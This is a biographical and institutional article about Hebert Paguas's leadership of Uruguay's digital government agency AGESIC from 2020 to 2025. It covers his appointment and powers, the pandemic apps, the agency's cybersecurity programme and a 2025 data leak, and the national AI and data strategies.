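# Hebert Paguas: career in Uruguayan public administration and leadership of AGESIC

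## Career, appointment and powers as head of AGESIC

Hebert Paguas is a Uruguayan public official who ran AGESIC, the country's digital government agency, from June 2020 until the change of government in March 2025. AGESIC, the Agency for Electronic Government and the Information and Knowledge Society, answers directly to the Presidency of the Republic. For at least part of his term, Paguas was also director general of the Presidency.

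The head of AGESIC has an unusually wide remit. The agency handles digital services, cybersecurity, access to public information and the protection of personal data, responsibilities that several institutions share in most of Latin America. Aguirre (2025) describes this arrangement as unique in the region in *Agesic*, a study for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The agency also works on electronic health records and on national strategy for data and artificial intelligence.

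### The agency and its executive director

Uruguay created AGESIC in December 2005 through article 72 of Law 17.930. Since 2000, a National Committee for the Information Society, chaired by the President, had been responsible for setting the country's digital strategy, and an office called Uruguay en Red did the committee's practical work. According to Aguirre, that office had become almost inactive within a few years, partly because of the economic downturn and changes of leadership, and by 2004 Uruguay had neither a clear digital strategy nor an institution able to carry one out. AGESIC took over the committee's duties and received technical autonomy. It had about 30 staff in 2008 and more than 200 a few years later.

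AGESIC's duties grew as the agency did. It now designs digital government policy, writes technical standards for public bodies, checks whether they comply, runs systems that the whole state shares and represents Uruguay abroad on these subjects. *Digital transformation in Uruguay*, a slide presentation by Paguas on the United Nations' public administration site, describes the mission similarly, as leading the digital government strategy and creating the rules, institutions and infrastructure it needs.

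An unpaid board, the Consejo Directivo Honorario (Honorary Board), sits above the executive director. It sets the agency's general lines of action and assesses its performance. The founding law provided for six members, but since 2011 the law has provided for five: the executive director, a representative of the Presidency and three people whom the executive branch appoints. The executive director therefore has a vote when the board assesses the agency he or she runs.

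The executive director sits on AGESIC's Board, represents the agency and is in charge of its operating structure, according to the resolution that filled the post after Paguas (Presidencia de la República, 2025). An organisation chart that AGESIC (2015) adopted five years before Paguas arrived put the project office, legal advice, international relations and innovation directly under the Executive Directorate, with separate areas for digital citizenship, public bodies and technology. The agency has reorganised itself repeatedly since its creation. Aguirre counts eight areas in the present structure, including digital health, information security and a unit that runs the state's data centre.

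The executive director also has a seat on the councils of three regulators attached to the agency:

- the Unidad Reguladora y de Control de Datos Personales (URCDP), which supervises the personal data law of 2008;
- the Unidad de Acceso a la Información Pública (UAIP), which oversees the law on access to public information, also of 2008;
- the Unidad de Certificación Electrónica (UCE), which regulates digital signatures and electronic certification under a law of 2009.

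These units depend on AGESIC for their budget but have technical autonomy. Each has a three-member executive council, made up of AGESIC's executive director and two people chosen for their experience in the field. The other two members can outvote the director, but only the director sits on all three councils by virtue of the office. The regulators' independence therefore depends heavily on the other two members of each council.

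### Education and earlier posts

No official CV of Paguas has been found, and his education and his career before 2020 have not been established. Conference programmes are the most likely place to find one. In November 2022 he spoke on the first day of a ministerial summit on digital government in the Americas. His presentation, *Uruguay* (Paguas, 2022), covered the role of the public sector in digital transformation. The summit's speaker notes on gob.pe, the Peruvian government's portal, include short biographies of three AGESIC employees and of Rodrigo Ferrés, the deputy secretary of Uruguay's Presidency, but none of Paguas. When the Presidencia de la República sent him to a meeting on digital transformation in the Caribbean in May 2023, it gave his "idoneidad técnica" (technical suitability) as the reason but listed no qualifications.

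Paguas's predecessor, José Clastornik, is much better documented. According to *Jose Clastornik*, a profile from ICEGOV, an international conference on electronic governance, he trained as a civil engineer at Uruguay's University of the Republic and took a master's degree at the Technion in Israel. He had run the state telephone company's information technology firm and held executive posts in multinational companies before the President chose him to lead AGESIC.

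### The appointment of June 2020

Clastornik became executive director in 2007 and was still the only person to have held the post when the government changed in March 2020. That is about thirteen years, although Aguirre gives his length of service as fifteen and O'Reilly's *José Clastornik*, a book chapter about him, gives fourteen. He stayed through three presidential terms under the party that had governed since 2005, and left after it lost power and Luis Lacalle Pou became President.

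The Presidency appointed Paguas by Resolution SP/140 of 18 June 2020, according to AGESIC's *Resolución Nº 007/020* (2020), a Board decision from that August. It is unclear who ran the agency in the roughly three months between the two men's tenures.

One document could suggest that Paguas was already at work during that interval. AGESIC's *Resolución Nº 005/020* (2020) carries his signature and concerns a staffing change that took effect on 1 May 2020, seven weeks before his appointment. Laura Nahabetian, coordinator of the data protection regulator, had gone on secondment to the House of Representatives in March. The Board authorised Gonzalo Sosa, a lawyer and notary at the agency, to carry out her duties for up to eighteen months and receive the difference in salary.

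But the Board issued the resolution on 2 September, on the basis of its meeting of 19 August, and made it effective from May, presumably so that Sosa would receive the higher pay for work he had already taken on. Paguas was approving an earlier arrangement after the fact, so the document is not evidence that he acted as executive director before 18 June. It also illustrates the regulator's position, since AGESIC's Board decided who would stand in as the regulator's coordinator.

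The Board had changed as thoroughly as the directorate. AGESIC's *Acta 13/19* (2019), the minutes of a meeting in May 2019, lists the members as Jorge Abín, Clastornik, Ida Holz, Victoria Köster and Víctor Villar. None of them signed the Board's resolution of 28 August 2020. The four signatories were Paguas, Ferrés, Hugo Odizzio and Conrado Ramos. Oficina Nacional del Servicio Civil's *Vínculos laborales con el Estado 2021* lists Ramos as director of the national civil service office. At least two of Paguas's colleagues on the Board thus held, or soon came to hold, senior posts in or under the Presidency. Such colleagues could help an executive director who wanted to extend AGESIC's standards to the rest of the administration, but they also tied the Board closely to the government of the day.

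### Director general of the Presidency

Aguirre writes that Paguas was also director general of the Presidency when he took over AGESIC in June 2020. Presidencia de la República's *Memoria Anual 2021*, the government's annual report, confirms that he held the post the following year. It lists him fourth of the Presidency's four authorities, after Lacalle Pou, the secretary Álvaro Delgado and Ferrés. The start and end dates of his term as director general and the terms of his appointment are uncertain.

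The two jobs belong to different units of the Presidency, which is a single heading in the state budget, divided into "executing units" that manage their own staff and money. AGESIC is unit 010. A later directory of authorities on gub.uy, the Uruguayan state portal, lists the director general as the head of unit 001, which consists of the Presidency proper and its dependent offices. The directory classes the job as a position of particular trust, which the government fills at its own discretion.

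Much of the work in unit 001 is ordinary administration. According to the Presidency's annual report for 2021, the personnel division followed up COVID-19 cases among staff and prepared older employees for retirement. The electronic government division ran the networks and telephones in the Presidency's buildings. It resolved 7,713 support requests that year, and the switchboard handled 55,000 calls. The division also developed software for other offices under the Presidency, including the road safety unit and the secretariat against money laundering.

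The double appointment could have helped AGESIC, whose standards bind other public bodies, some of which will always have reasons to delay. An agency head who works every day alongside the President's secretary and deputy secretary can bring disputes to them quickly. He can also test a new system in his own offices before asking a ministry to adopt it.

The arrangement was also awkward because it put Paguas on both sides of several relationships. AGESIC provides the private cloud that holds the information of the Presidency's units, so he led both the supplier and one of its main customers. In 2021 the Presidency's electronic government division, which he also headed, underwent a security audit based on the Cybersecurity Framework that AGESIC had written. He also held one of the three seats on the council of the access to information regulator, which oversees the whole state, including the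 Presidency. Certain checks therefore relied more on his colleagues and subordinates than they would have if two people had held the two posts, though none of this establishes that he favoured one office over the other.

AGESIC had hundreds of thousands of users and had to respond to a pandemic, while unit 001 had its own divisions to manage. It is not known how Paguas divided his time between the two.

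### What he could sign

The Board set two rules for his signing powers at its meeting of 19 August 2020 and confirmed them in the resolution of 28 August.

For resolutions that the Board itself adopted, Paguas needed a second signature, from either Sosa or Bárbara Dei Cas. The Board made the decision, and the signatories only gave it formal effect. In line with this rule, Paguas and Dei Cas signed the September resolution on the data protection coordinator. That resolution changed the pay and duties of Sosa, the other possible co-signatory.

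The Board allowed Paguas to sign agreements with other bodies alone only if they concerned assets that AGESIC provides, such as a shared software system, or cost the agency nothing. This makes sense because AGESIC regularly supplies shared tools, and each ministry or municipality that adopts one may need an agreement. Requiring the Board to sign every time would slow the process, since its members are unpaid and have other jobs.

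The second signature was a limited check on Paguas, because both possible co-signatories worked under him. Sosa and Dei Cas jointly ran AGESIC's general secretariat and legal division on an interim basis, and his own office had just assigned them those roles through executive director's resolution 057/020, also dated 28 August. They could catch a legal error but were poorly placed to resist him on policy.

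The numbering of these documents also suggests that the executive director made routine decisions far more often than the Board. By late August 2020, the executive director's series for the year had reached number 57, while the Board's had reached number 7, although some of the 57 must date from before Paguas's arrival.

Larger commitments were referred to the Presidency. On 9 December 2020, the Presidencia de la República (2020) issued a resolution dealing with a planned agreement between AGESIC, Uruguay's international cooperation agency and UNDP to support the digital transformation of the state. The parties concluded the agreement two days later. The Presidencia de la República later said that UNDP was to help AGESIC finish one programme for improving public services and carry out another in support of the digital government strategy.

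Official travel also required approval. The Presidency designated Paguas and an AGESIC legal adviser, Jimena Hernández, to attend the November 2022 meetings. It also noted in the resolution that Uruguay was about to rejoin the executive committee of Red GEALC, the network of digital government authorities in Latin America and the Caribbean, for two years on behalf of the Mercosur countries. The World Bank then invited Paguas to be a panellist at a conference in São Paulo on 9 and 10 May 2023. The resolution on that trip, dated 8 May, came from the deputy secretary's office (Presidencia de la República, 2023). Ferrés had held that office in 2021 and had sat with Paguas on AGESIC's Board.

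### The successors

After Yamandú Orsi succeeded Lacalle Pou in March 2025, the new government gave the two posts Paguas had held to different people. On 6 March the Presidencia de la República appointed Daniel Mordecki executive director of AGESIC. The directorate general went to Diego Pastorín, whom the Presidencia de la República's *Memorias 2025* (2026) lists among the Presidency's authorities. Paguas had led AGESIC for about four years and eight months, close to a full presidential term.

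Mordecki stayed for little more than nine months. The Presidencia de la República (2025) accepted his resignation on 23 December 2025, with effect from 17 December, and gave no reason for it. It then appointed Cristina Zubillaga in a resolution whose published copy is undated. According to her International Institute of Communications speaker profile, *Cristina Zubillaga*, she is a computer engineer who belonged to AGESIC's Honorary Board in 2006 and 2007 and was the agency's deputy director from 2010 to 2015. In 2024 and 2025 she advised the directorate general of the Presidency, the office that Paguas had headed in 2021.

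## Digital government and cybersecurity, 2020–2025

When Paguas arrived, AGESIC had just finished the largest project in its history. In 2015 the government had told it to put every central government procedure online, starting from a list of 1,630. According to Aguirre, by the end of 2019 people could start all of these procedures online and complete 93% of them there. *Programa de Fortalecimiento de la Ciberseguridad en Uruguay* (Rocha, 2023), a mid-term evaluation of AGESIC's cybersecurity programme, gives a slightly lower figure of 95% for procedures that people could start online in 2020. Either way, putting more forms online would have achieved little, so further improvement would have to come from simplifying services and protecting the systems behind them.

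Paguas also inherited most of the systems and rules for digital government. AGESIC and the state telephone company, Antel, had built REDuy, a fibre-optic network that connects public bodies. Health providers had been legally required to adopt the national electronic health record since 2017. People could already use a single login, ID Uruguay, to access many services.

### The pandemic response

The government declared a health emergency on 13 March 2020, through Decree 93/020. Paguas took over AGESIC three months later, in June, so part of the agency's response predates him. Aguirre's wording wrongly places the declaration in June as well.

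The best-known tool was the CoronavirusUY app, which AGESIC developed with private companies under the supervision of the health ministry and the data protection regulator. The app gave people information about the pandemic, put them in touch with a medical team and warned them of possible exposure to the virus. Later, it also let them book vaccinations. AGESIC built a shared system for health providers to track COVID-19 cases across the country. Other systems managed the vaccination campaign and the entry of travellers into Uruguay, and automated assistants guided people through health questionnaires.

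Officials working from home could not reach services that ran only inside REDuy. AGESIC helped public bodies install virtual private networks (encrypted connections into an office network) and created REDuy Remoto, a service that gave home workers access to REDuy itself. It surveyed each body's digital capacity to find out which ones needed help. It also worked with Parliament so that both chambers and their committees could meet online.

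In a 2021 slide presentation, *Estrategia Covid-19 y Política Digital Uruguay*, Paguas described all this as a strategy of using several channels at once to inform people and trace cases. He also listed a "Covid-uy passport" and a central store of health data among the tools. Neither he nor Aguirre gives figures for how many people used the app or how many exposures it detected. There is therefore good evidence of the range of tools AGESIC produced, but only weak evidence of their effect on the epidemic.

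### The Agenda Uruguay Digital 2025

The government's main digital plan, the Agenda Uruguay Digital 2025, dates from 4 May 2021, when the executive approved it in Decree 134/021. The plan sets twelve objectives in five areas, and its first version had 53 goals. Agesic's *Agenda Uruguay Digital 2025* (2023), the updated edition, lists the areas as:

- an inclusive digital society;
- competitiveness and innovation in strategic sectors;
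- transparency, efficiency and leadership in the public sector;
- telecommunications infrastructure, connectivity and cybersecurity;
- the legal framework for digital policy.

Many of the goals have little to do with AGESIC's own work, including a virtual police station, automatic road tolls and a weather radar, but the agency had to monitor every goal. Each has at least one indicator, which AGESIC had to publish on a website and report on every year.

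AGESIC also helped carry out the plan. It is listed among the bodies responsible for ten of the twelve objectives, all except employment and connectivity, and its Honorary Board endorsed the goals. The agency was therefore largely assessing its own work at the mid-term review, when it rated 15 of the 53 goals as ahead of schedule, 36 as on time and two as slow. AGESIC summarized this as "more than half" of the goals going to plan or better, although its ratings put the figure at 51 of 53.

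The review reworded one of the two slow goals after plans for its underlying projects changed. This was presumably goal 7, on digital health, the only goal the review altered. The new text focuses on electronic prescriptions for outpatients and on the quality and security of health data. Revising a goal in this way could itself help put it back on schedule.

The review also added four goals: a national cybersecurity strategy, a body to oversee the strategies on artificial intelligence and data, technical education, and support for new technology companies. AGESIC published the update in December 2023, but the President approved it by decree only in October 2024, with less than five months of his term left. The decree again made AGESIC responsible for monitoring the plan and evaluating its results (Presidencia de Uruguay, 2024).

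In his 2021 slides, Paguas singled out three of the twelve objectives for separate treatment: digital citizenship, data as an asset and cybersecurity. Digital citizenship here means people's ability to exercise their rights and meet their obligations online. In *Desafíos y nuevas estrategias para una sociedad digital resiliente* (2023), he named four priority national strategies. Three matched his 2021 choices, and the fourth was artificial intelligence.

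### From online forms to redesigned services

Aguirre describes the years after 2020 as an attempt to change government procedures, with offices exchanging information so that the public does less of the work. Putting a form online can leave a bad procedure unchanged, because the applicant may still have to get a certificate from one office and upload it for another.

The most ambitious version is what AGESIC calls a "hyperconnected" service, which combines procedures from several public bodies into one process on one screen. The agenda's goals had included such services for migrants, small businesses and investors, among others. In his 2023 presentation, Paguas said AGESIC had settled on a method for building them and had applied it to legal residence and solar energy.

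He named the residence service without describing its steps, but the tools that AGESIC supplies to public bodies indicate how one would work:

1. The applicant signs in through ID Uruguay and fills in a single form.
2. The software sends each office involved its part of the case.
3. Where another public body already holds a document, the office requests the data through AGESIC's interoperability platform, and the applicant does not have to fetch a copy.
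4. The applicant follows the case through a tracking system and receives the decision as a digital notification.

The criminal record certificate, which Paguas reported in the same slides as fully digital, is the kind of document offices could exchange this way.

The software is probably easier than getting each office to trust data it did not collect and accept a sequence of steps it does not control. Aguirre's interviewees said that some public bodies resisted AGESIC's systems because they wanted to keep control of their own, and others because staff feared their work would become redundant.

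Simplification progressed slowly, according to the only broad count. By 2019 AGESIC and its partners had eliminated 11% of the 1,630 procedures on the 2015 list, or about 179. By the end of the 2020–2024 period the total was 14%, or about 228. That is roughly 50 more in five years, though the true number could be from about 33 to 65 because Aguirre gives whole percentages. AGESIC and its partners had probably eliminated the easiest procedures first. The count may also miss some of the redesign, since a linked service can spare people several visits even if each procedure still exists.

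Figures on use are more favourable. The share of internet users who had paid for a procedure or service online in the previous year rose from 32% in 2020 to 57% in 2024. Some of that increase would have happened under any director, because the pandemic pushed people online everywhere.

Paguas also reported changes that were further from completion. The government's phone app had begun sending people personal notices, including some about the 2023 census. AGESIC was developing digital credentials for an electronic document wallet and had written a first version of a cloud computing strategy for the state.

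He also reported that every ministry had moved to the common portal, gub.uy, which by then held 64 sites. A shared portal is easier for the public to use, but a single fault can affect all of it. This happened on 7 November 2024, and people could not complete procedures online. Paguas told Subrayado, a television news programme, that no information had been lost.

Most of this account of redesign comes from people who worked on it. Aguirre consulted official documents and statistics, but all fifteen interviewees she lists, including Paguas, held or had held posts at AGESIC or its attached units. They are better placed to explain what the agency was trying to do than to judge whether it succeeded. Still, the study does not always flatter Paguas. It lists strong leadership among the reasons for AGESIC's success and describes it as a feature of the three periods before he arrived.

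### Signatures, identity and the UN index

A digital signature is useful abroad only if software there can trace it to a trusted certifying authority, and each country has its own. AGESIC's signature site, firma.gub.uy, can now verify signatures from Uruguay, Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay. Aguirre dates the service to 2024, but Paguas had listed it among the achievements of 2023. He may have been counting the technical work and she the public launch. In 2024 AGESIC also connected ID Uruguay with GOV.br, the Brazilian government's login.

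The United Nations ranked Uruguay 24th in the world for electronic government in 2024, and first in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to Aguirre. On the underlying index, which runs from 0 to 1, Uruguay scored 0.79 in 2018, 0.85 in 2020, 0.84 in 2022 and 0.90 in 2024. Paguas took office in the middle of 2020, so he had little effect on that year's score. The index also measures telecommunications and education, over which AGESIC has limited influence.

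### Wider powers over cybersecurity

Within digital government, AGESIC's legal authority grew most in cybersecurity under Paguas. In December 2020 Parliament made the agency responsible for protecting cybersecurity nationally and for auditing public bodies and private providers of critical services, under article 149 of Law 18.719, as reworded by article 84 of Law 19.924. Aguirre cites article 88 of the second law, apparently by mistake, since according to Maneiro's AGESIC presentation, *Agenda Digital Uruguay 2025*, that article covers digital accessibility.

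Articles 78 to 84 of Law 20.212, from November 2023, added duties for the organisations that AGESIC oversees and created a national register of incidents. The detailed rules came on 20 February 2025, in a decree that the Presidencia de Uruguay (2025) issued in the last days of the Lacalle Pou government. It covers all public bodies and private ones in sectors such as health, energy, banking and drinking water. They must:

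- report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it;
- name a person responsible for information security;
- keep the audit records of their systems for at least twelve months;
- adopt AGESIC's Cybersecurity Framework.

The decree also allows CERTuy, the national incident response centre inside AGESIC, to monitor the systems of critical organisations in coordination with them or their regulators. During an incident, CERTuy can intervene directly, but only with the organisation's agreement or together with the authority for that sector. AGESIC can demand corrections and formally warn organisations that do not comply.

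The effect of these powers will depend on whether the agency uses them. Aguirre found that AGESIC had rarely used its power to impose penalties and had preferred persuasion, which helped at first but did not secure consistent compliance. Paguas left too soon after the decree to show whether he would have been stricter. The rules have lasted, and in July 2026 the Presidencia de Uruguay added a requirement that central government bodies open formal proceedings as soon as they confirm an incident.

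The National Cybersecurity Strategy for 2024–2030 is part of the same effort. Its first pillar, governance, includes making cybersecurity a management objective in organisations that run critical services, according to the contents list on gub.uy. Notes on gub.uy, apparently from a consultation on the draft, record complaints that the objectives were generic and that the proposed actions could have suited any country.

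### What the cybersecurity programme achieved

Rocha's evaluation, which covers results to the end of 2022, is the most detailed outside review of this work. The programme it assessed began in October 2019, before Paguas led AGESIC, with an $8 million loan from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) and $2 million from Uruguay.

By 2022, 1,510 people had taken at least 40 hours of cybersecurity training, about ten times the target of 150, which suggests that the target was too low. Women made up 47% of those trained, against a target of 15%. The programme also met its target for monitoring. AGESIC's security operations centre, which watches networks for signs of attack, was covering eleven ministries, up from two in 2018.

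Two other measures missed their targets. CERTuy detected 4,169 incidents in 2022, fewer than the planned 6,000. Of these, 3% had a high impact, double the target of about 1.5% and up from 2.1% in 2018. AGESIC staff told Rocha that this second measure was unreliable because they could not clearly distinguish incidents that were serious from the start from those that became serious later. They also complained that the programme paid for more people to detect incidents but not to contain them at CERTuy.

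Rocha found that AGESIC had delivered nearly all the equipment and training materials due by 2022, but he was measuring against revised targets. The original plan included an intrusion detection system and 60 newly trained teachers by that date. AGESIC delivered neither, and the revised plan had moved both to later years.

The programme treated a rise in detected incidents as a success, and aimed for 10,000 a year by its end, because an organisation with poor monitoring records few incidents however often attackers get in. Detections rose by 69% when AGESIC launched its monitoring service for government bodies. The later figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the table below, the totals and percentages come from Aguirre, and the last column is their product.

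| Year | Incidents detected and handled | Share of high or very high severity | Approximate number of serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,798 | 1.4% | 39 |
| 2021 | 3,948 | 1.3% | 51 |
| 2022 | 4,169 | 3.0% | 125 |
| 2023 | 4,968 | 1.0% | 50 |
| 2024 | 14,264 | 0.5% | 71 |

The total number of incidents almost tripled between 2023 and 2024, while serious incidents rose by about 40% and stayed well below their 2022 level. By 2023 AGESIC had installed software that automates detection and the first response, and had begun monitoring more public bodies. Better detection therefore probably explains much of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because serious incidents are harder to overlook and they increased too. Telenoche, another television news programme, reported the 2024 total as one cyberattack on the state every 30 minutes. The total works out to one incident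 every 37 minutes, and not every incident is a successful attack.

### The leak of February 2025

In Paguas's last weeks in office, AGESIC itself was hit by a cyberattack. On 11 February 2025 Telenoche reported that criminals had leaked a database with information on more than 500,000 Uruguayans and put it up for sale. A cybersecurity company, Birmingham Cyber Arms, had raised the alarm on X. According to Prensa Latina's *Uruguayan government investigates dimensions of cyber-attack* (2025), the attackers advertised 574,600 records, including 404,568 email addresses and 87,238 telephone numbers. These are the sellers' own figures, and one person can have several records, so the number of people affected may be lower.

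Paguas confirmed the leak but not its size. He said the data, which included telephone numbers and email addresses, came from the system AGESIC used to manage its contacts with the public. The database was still working, he said, but the agency had cut internet access to the part that stores and processes the data. AGESIC began a forensic analysis on 12 February, and Paguas told Subrayado that the agency would explain what had happened when the analysis was finished.

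The investigation put AGESIC in an awkward position. By law, CERTuy and the data protection regulator decide together how to respond when an organisation loses personal data. CERTuy is part of AGESIC, which had suffered the leak, and Paguas sat on the regulator's council.

The results of the forensic analysis and the date of the intrusion are not known. Paguas left about three weeks after the leak became public, and it is unclear whether anyone in Parliament or the government held him responsible.

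A second leak came to light after he left. According to Prensa Latina's *Cybercriminals attack Uruguay again* (2025), a group called Tacuara released data from AGESIC on 1.6 million people, including their COVID-19 vaccination details, on 25 June 2025. There is no evidence that the two leaks were connected.

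## Data and artificial intelligence policy, 2020–2025

AGESIC wrote Uruguay's first strategy on artificial intelligence (AI) largely before Paguas took charge, and limited it to the state's own use of the technology. Under him, the agency replaced it with a national strategy that also covers companies and universities, and wrote a companion strategy for data. AGESIC's work in this field is well documented, but there is very little evidence of Paguas's own views on it.

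### The strategy of 2020

AGESIC's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial para el Gobierno Digital* (2020) is a consultation draft dated only by year. Staff probably wrote much of it in 2019, since they described a national data science roadmap as forthcoming and the government launched it that year. Javier Barreiro, a former director of information technology at AGESIC, had promoted the strategy, according to the Gobierno de Uruguay's notes on a later meeting of experts. The strategy was approved in 2020, but it is unclear whether this happened before or after Paguas's appointment in June.

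The drafting group, whose members came from technology, law, sociology and medicine, looked closely at Canada and Italy because both had focused on AI in public services. It settled on nine principles. Under these principles, public bodies should use AI only where it adds value to a process, and should disclose their algorithms, training data and test results. An identifiable person should answer for the consequences of each system, and humans should resolve any ethical dilemma. AGESIC planned to train staff in every body of the central administration.

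The published version, the Uruguayan government's *Estrategia IA*, kept the aim of promoting responsible use of AI within public administration. It did not cover private companies, schools or the labour market. That omission was hard to defend by 2023, when ChatGPT was in wide use and Uruguay was signing up to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which applies well beyond government. AGESIC began revising the strategy in June that year.

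### The mandate in Law 20.212

Parliament gave the revision a legal basis five months after it began. Article 74 of Law 20.212, of 6 November 2023, made AGESIC responsible for designing and developing a national strategy for the public and private sectors, based on international standards. The AI strategy had to be consistent with the data strategy because AI systems depend on data. The resulting strategy, Gobierno de Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024*, also incorporates the principles of the 2008 data protection law, as the article required.

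Article 74 set ethical development, human rights and technological innovation as the criteria for any future AI regulation, but did not regulate AI itself. In June 2024, AGESIC sent Parliament a report with recommendations based on these criteria. The report covered institutions and governance; ethics, rights and democracy; and responsible innovation. Parliament does not appear to have acted on it quickly. In a December 2025 decree, the Presidencia de la República (2025) still described AI regulation as a future possibility.

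Article 75 concerns controlled test environments, often called regulatory sandboxes, in which a company or public body temporarily tries out a new technology under official supervision, sometimes with an exemption from the usual rules. AGESIC had to propose the detailed regulations. It also had to sit with the data protection regulator, URCDP, on a committee that would give its opinion on projects before they began, according to Agesic's *Comité Técnico de Evaluación de Entornos Controlados Reglamento Interno* (2026). The regulations took effect nine months after Paguas left.

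In October 2022 Parliament gave URCDP, on whose council Paguas sat, the power to set criteria and procedures for certain automated processing of personal data. This earlier, less prominent change may matter more to people subject to automated decisions.

### The dialogue of 2023

AGESIC opened the public part of the revision on 28 June 2023 and held a second session on 6 July. Paguas took part in the opening with María Isabel Mejía of CAF, the Latin American development bank, and Eleonora Lamm of UNESCO's regional office. Gobierno de Uruguay's *Mesa de diálogo “Inteligencia Artificial”* (2023), the official account, does not include his remarks.

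On the first day, six groups discussed the 2020 strategy as a whole. On the second, each took a set of themes and tried to agree on priorities:

- institutions, regulation and evaluation;
- human rights, ethics, transparency and accountability;
- training, talent and the effects of AI on work;
- technology, adoption and security;
- research and development;
- the management and use of data.

Some of the sharpest criticism of the strategy came from inside AGESIC. Valeria Colombo objected that it presented the benefits of AI as certain and the risks as only potential. Her colleague Gabriel Hernández saw no relevant use cases and said that applying AI made no sense in some cases. Adrián Rosso, of the national employment and training institute, found the strategy too general and asked for specific targets. Ana Tuduri, of the civil society group Data Uruguay, wanted measurable goals, a body responsible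 for each measure, openness about funding, and a policy that would not depend on each government's approach.

The participants disagreed about how firmly a new strategy should bind the state. María Eugenia Corti, of Montevideo's departmental government, called for a shorter text that placed obligations on public bodies. Gonzalo Arzúa, of the social security bank, preferred a flexible one that would help those bodies carry out projects and get answers to their questions within a week. Verónica Salaberry, of the state insurance company, complained that strict regulation already put it at a disadvantage against international competitors.

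Views on data were similarly split. Ana Erosa, also of the state insurer, wanted freedom to use data as the need arose. Marcos Israel Cúneo, of the national human rights institution, argued that public bodies should combine their records only when indispensable, and that people should supervise any decision that might violate someone's rights. His objection applied to much of AGESIC's other work, because exchanging records between offices saves people trips but also makes it easier to build detailed profiles of them.

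María Inés Fariello, of the University of the Republic, asked for audits of algorithms and for caution with outside systems whose training data are unknown. Nicolás Antúnez, of the trade association LIDECO, wanted guarantees that transparency rules would not force companies to reveal the core of their business.

### Consultation and approval

AGESIC eventually held seven such meetings, with more than 300 participants, as well as discussion groups with children and adolescents. It had also assessed the country's readiness with a UNESCO method and examined its institutions with a CAF tool. Staff then checked with the relevant public bodies whether the proposals were feasible, and wrote a first draft.

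The public consultation ran from 16 September to 21 October 2024 and drew far fewer participants, 17 in all: six private-sector organisations, six individuals, four civil society groups and one multilateral body. AGESIC divided their 28 proposals into 78 points and accepted 63% of the points, or about 49, in whole or in part. It deferred some of the others to a later implementation roadmap.

Convergencia Latina's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) reported on 27 November 2024 that the public sector's Strategic Committee for Artificial Intelligence and Data had approved the strategy. AGESIC had created this committee under article 74, according to its *Inteligencia Artificial y Datos*. The committee's approval probably carries less legal weight than the presidential decree behind the Agenda Uruguay Digital. The approval came three months before the change of government,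 so Paguas had little time to carry out the strategy.

AGESIC's individual replies to its critics are not known, but the final text shows which of their points it accepted. Governance, which Hernández had wanted to add, became the first of three main areas. Cúneo's demand for human supervision became a general principle that applies whenever an AI system makes or helps make a decision. The strategy also partly addresses Colombo's complaint about risks by providing for a national discussion of unacceptable uses, which could lead to bans or moratoria.

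AGESIC did not adopt the obligations Corti sought, and it left the targets and responsible bodies that Rosso and Tuduri wanted to the roadmap. At another session, recorded by the Gobierno de Uruguay, Vera Babat of the company Abstracta proposed a national seal for ethical and responsible use of AI. The strategy does not include a seal and provides only for encouraging private companies to adopt ethical principles.

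### What the strategies contain

AGESIC led work on the data and AI strategies in coordination with the Strategic Committee. Gobierno de Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Datos del Uruguay 2030* is structured much like the AI strategy, but fewer people helped write it.

| | National AI Strategy 2024–2030 | National Data Strategy 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Main areas | Governance; capacities; sustainable development | Data governance; capacities and infrastructure; national development |
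| Principles | 10 | 7 |
| Lines of action | 12 | 12 |
| People consulted | More than 300 | More than 120 |
| Public institutions | More than 40 | More than 35 |
| Private-sector organisations | 45 | 12 |
| Civil society organisations | 11 | 8 |

The AI strategy's general aim is to use the technology for sustainable development and inclusive growth, safely, ethically and to people's benefit. Its 12 lines contain 70 actions. Many are preparatory, such as identifying gaps in intellectual property and civil liability law or studying how AI will affect employment. Others, such as AI infrastructure that every public body could use, would require large investments. The strategy contains no budget for them, although Fariello and Tuduri had both raised the question of funding. Its drafters acknowledged that infrastructure was a major challenge given Uruguay's economy and national budget.

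Regulation is the longest line, with 12 actions. They include rules for sectors such as health, education and finance; a policy for public purchases of AI; and audits where regulation requires them. The approach is "risk-based", with stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. The drafters were most concerned about discrimination, loss of privacy, disinformation, cyberattacks and damage to employment.

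According to the Gobierno de Uruguay, the strategy's principles apply to the public and private sectors but create no new legal obligation. They describe minimum practices for meeting existing duties, such as those under the laws on personal data and access to information. A company that ignored the strategy would therefore face a penalty only if it also broke one of those laws. The planned roadmap was to give each action a deadline, an indicator and a responsible institution, which would report its progress publicly every six months.

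The data strategy has a firmer legal basis. A 2010 law requires public bodies to exchange public information with one another and allows them to exchange personal information if they comply with the data protection law. A 2015 law requires them to publish certain information in open formats, which anyone can download and reuse. The national catalogue now holds more than 2,500 data sets, some from universities, companies and civil society. The strategy builds on these laws with lines of action in areas including data in the public sector, research and the economic use of data.

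One of its seven principles is data quality, for which AGESIC had already written a reference framework. The framework gives public bodies tools and guidelines for improving their data, and accompanies a common data vocabulary. Poor data can do more damage once offices share them, because a wrong address in one register can then affect a person's dealings with every office that uses it. An AI model trained on records that leave out part of the population may also work badly for those people. The AI strategy therefore includes data sets that reflect Uruguay's culture, institutions and population, and guidelines to reduce bias. It is unclear how widely public bodies use the framework or whether their data have improved as a result.

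### The observatory of AI in the state

In the 2020 draft, AGESIC planned a public-sector AI observatory to gather information for decisions about AI, and recommended monitoring projects in progress. The government included an observatory in its open government action plan for 2021–2024. Public institutions, civil society and academics contributed to the design, and AGESIC launched it in 2024.

At first the observatory offered the results of a first survey of AI uses in the state and a guide to algorithmic transparency, or openness about how automated systems reach their results. The guide is apparently the one listed in a database at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes as *Recommendations on algorithmic transparency aimed at state and non-state public bodies*. The access to information regulator, UAIP, wrote those recommendations in 2024 for technical teams in public bodies and presented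 them as an initial framework.

This was a real step, because people can't question the state's use of an algorithm they don't know exists. But it fell short of the 2020 principles, under which public bodies were to disclose their algorithms, training data and test results. A survey and recommendations do not compel them to do so. AGESIC seems to have considered the observatory unfinished, since the 2024 strategy includes plans to develop and consolidate it and make it a resource centre for sectors outside government as well.

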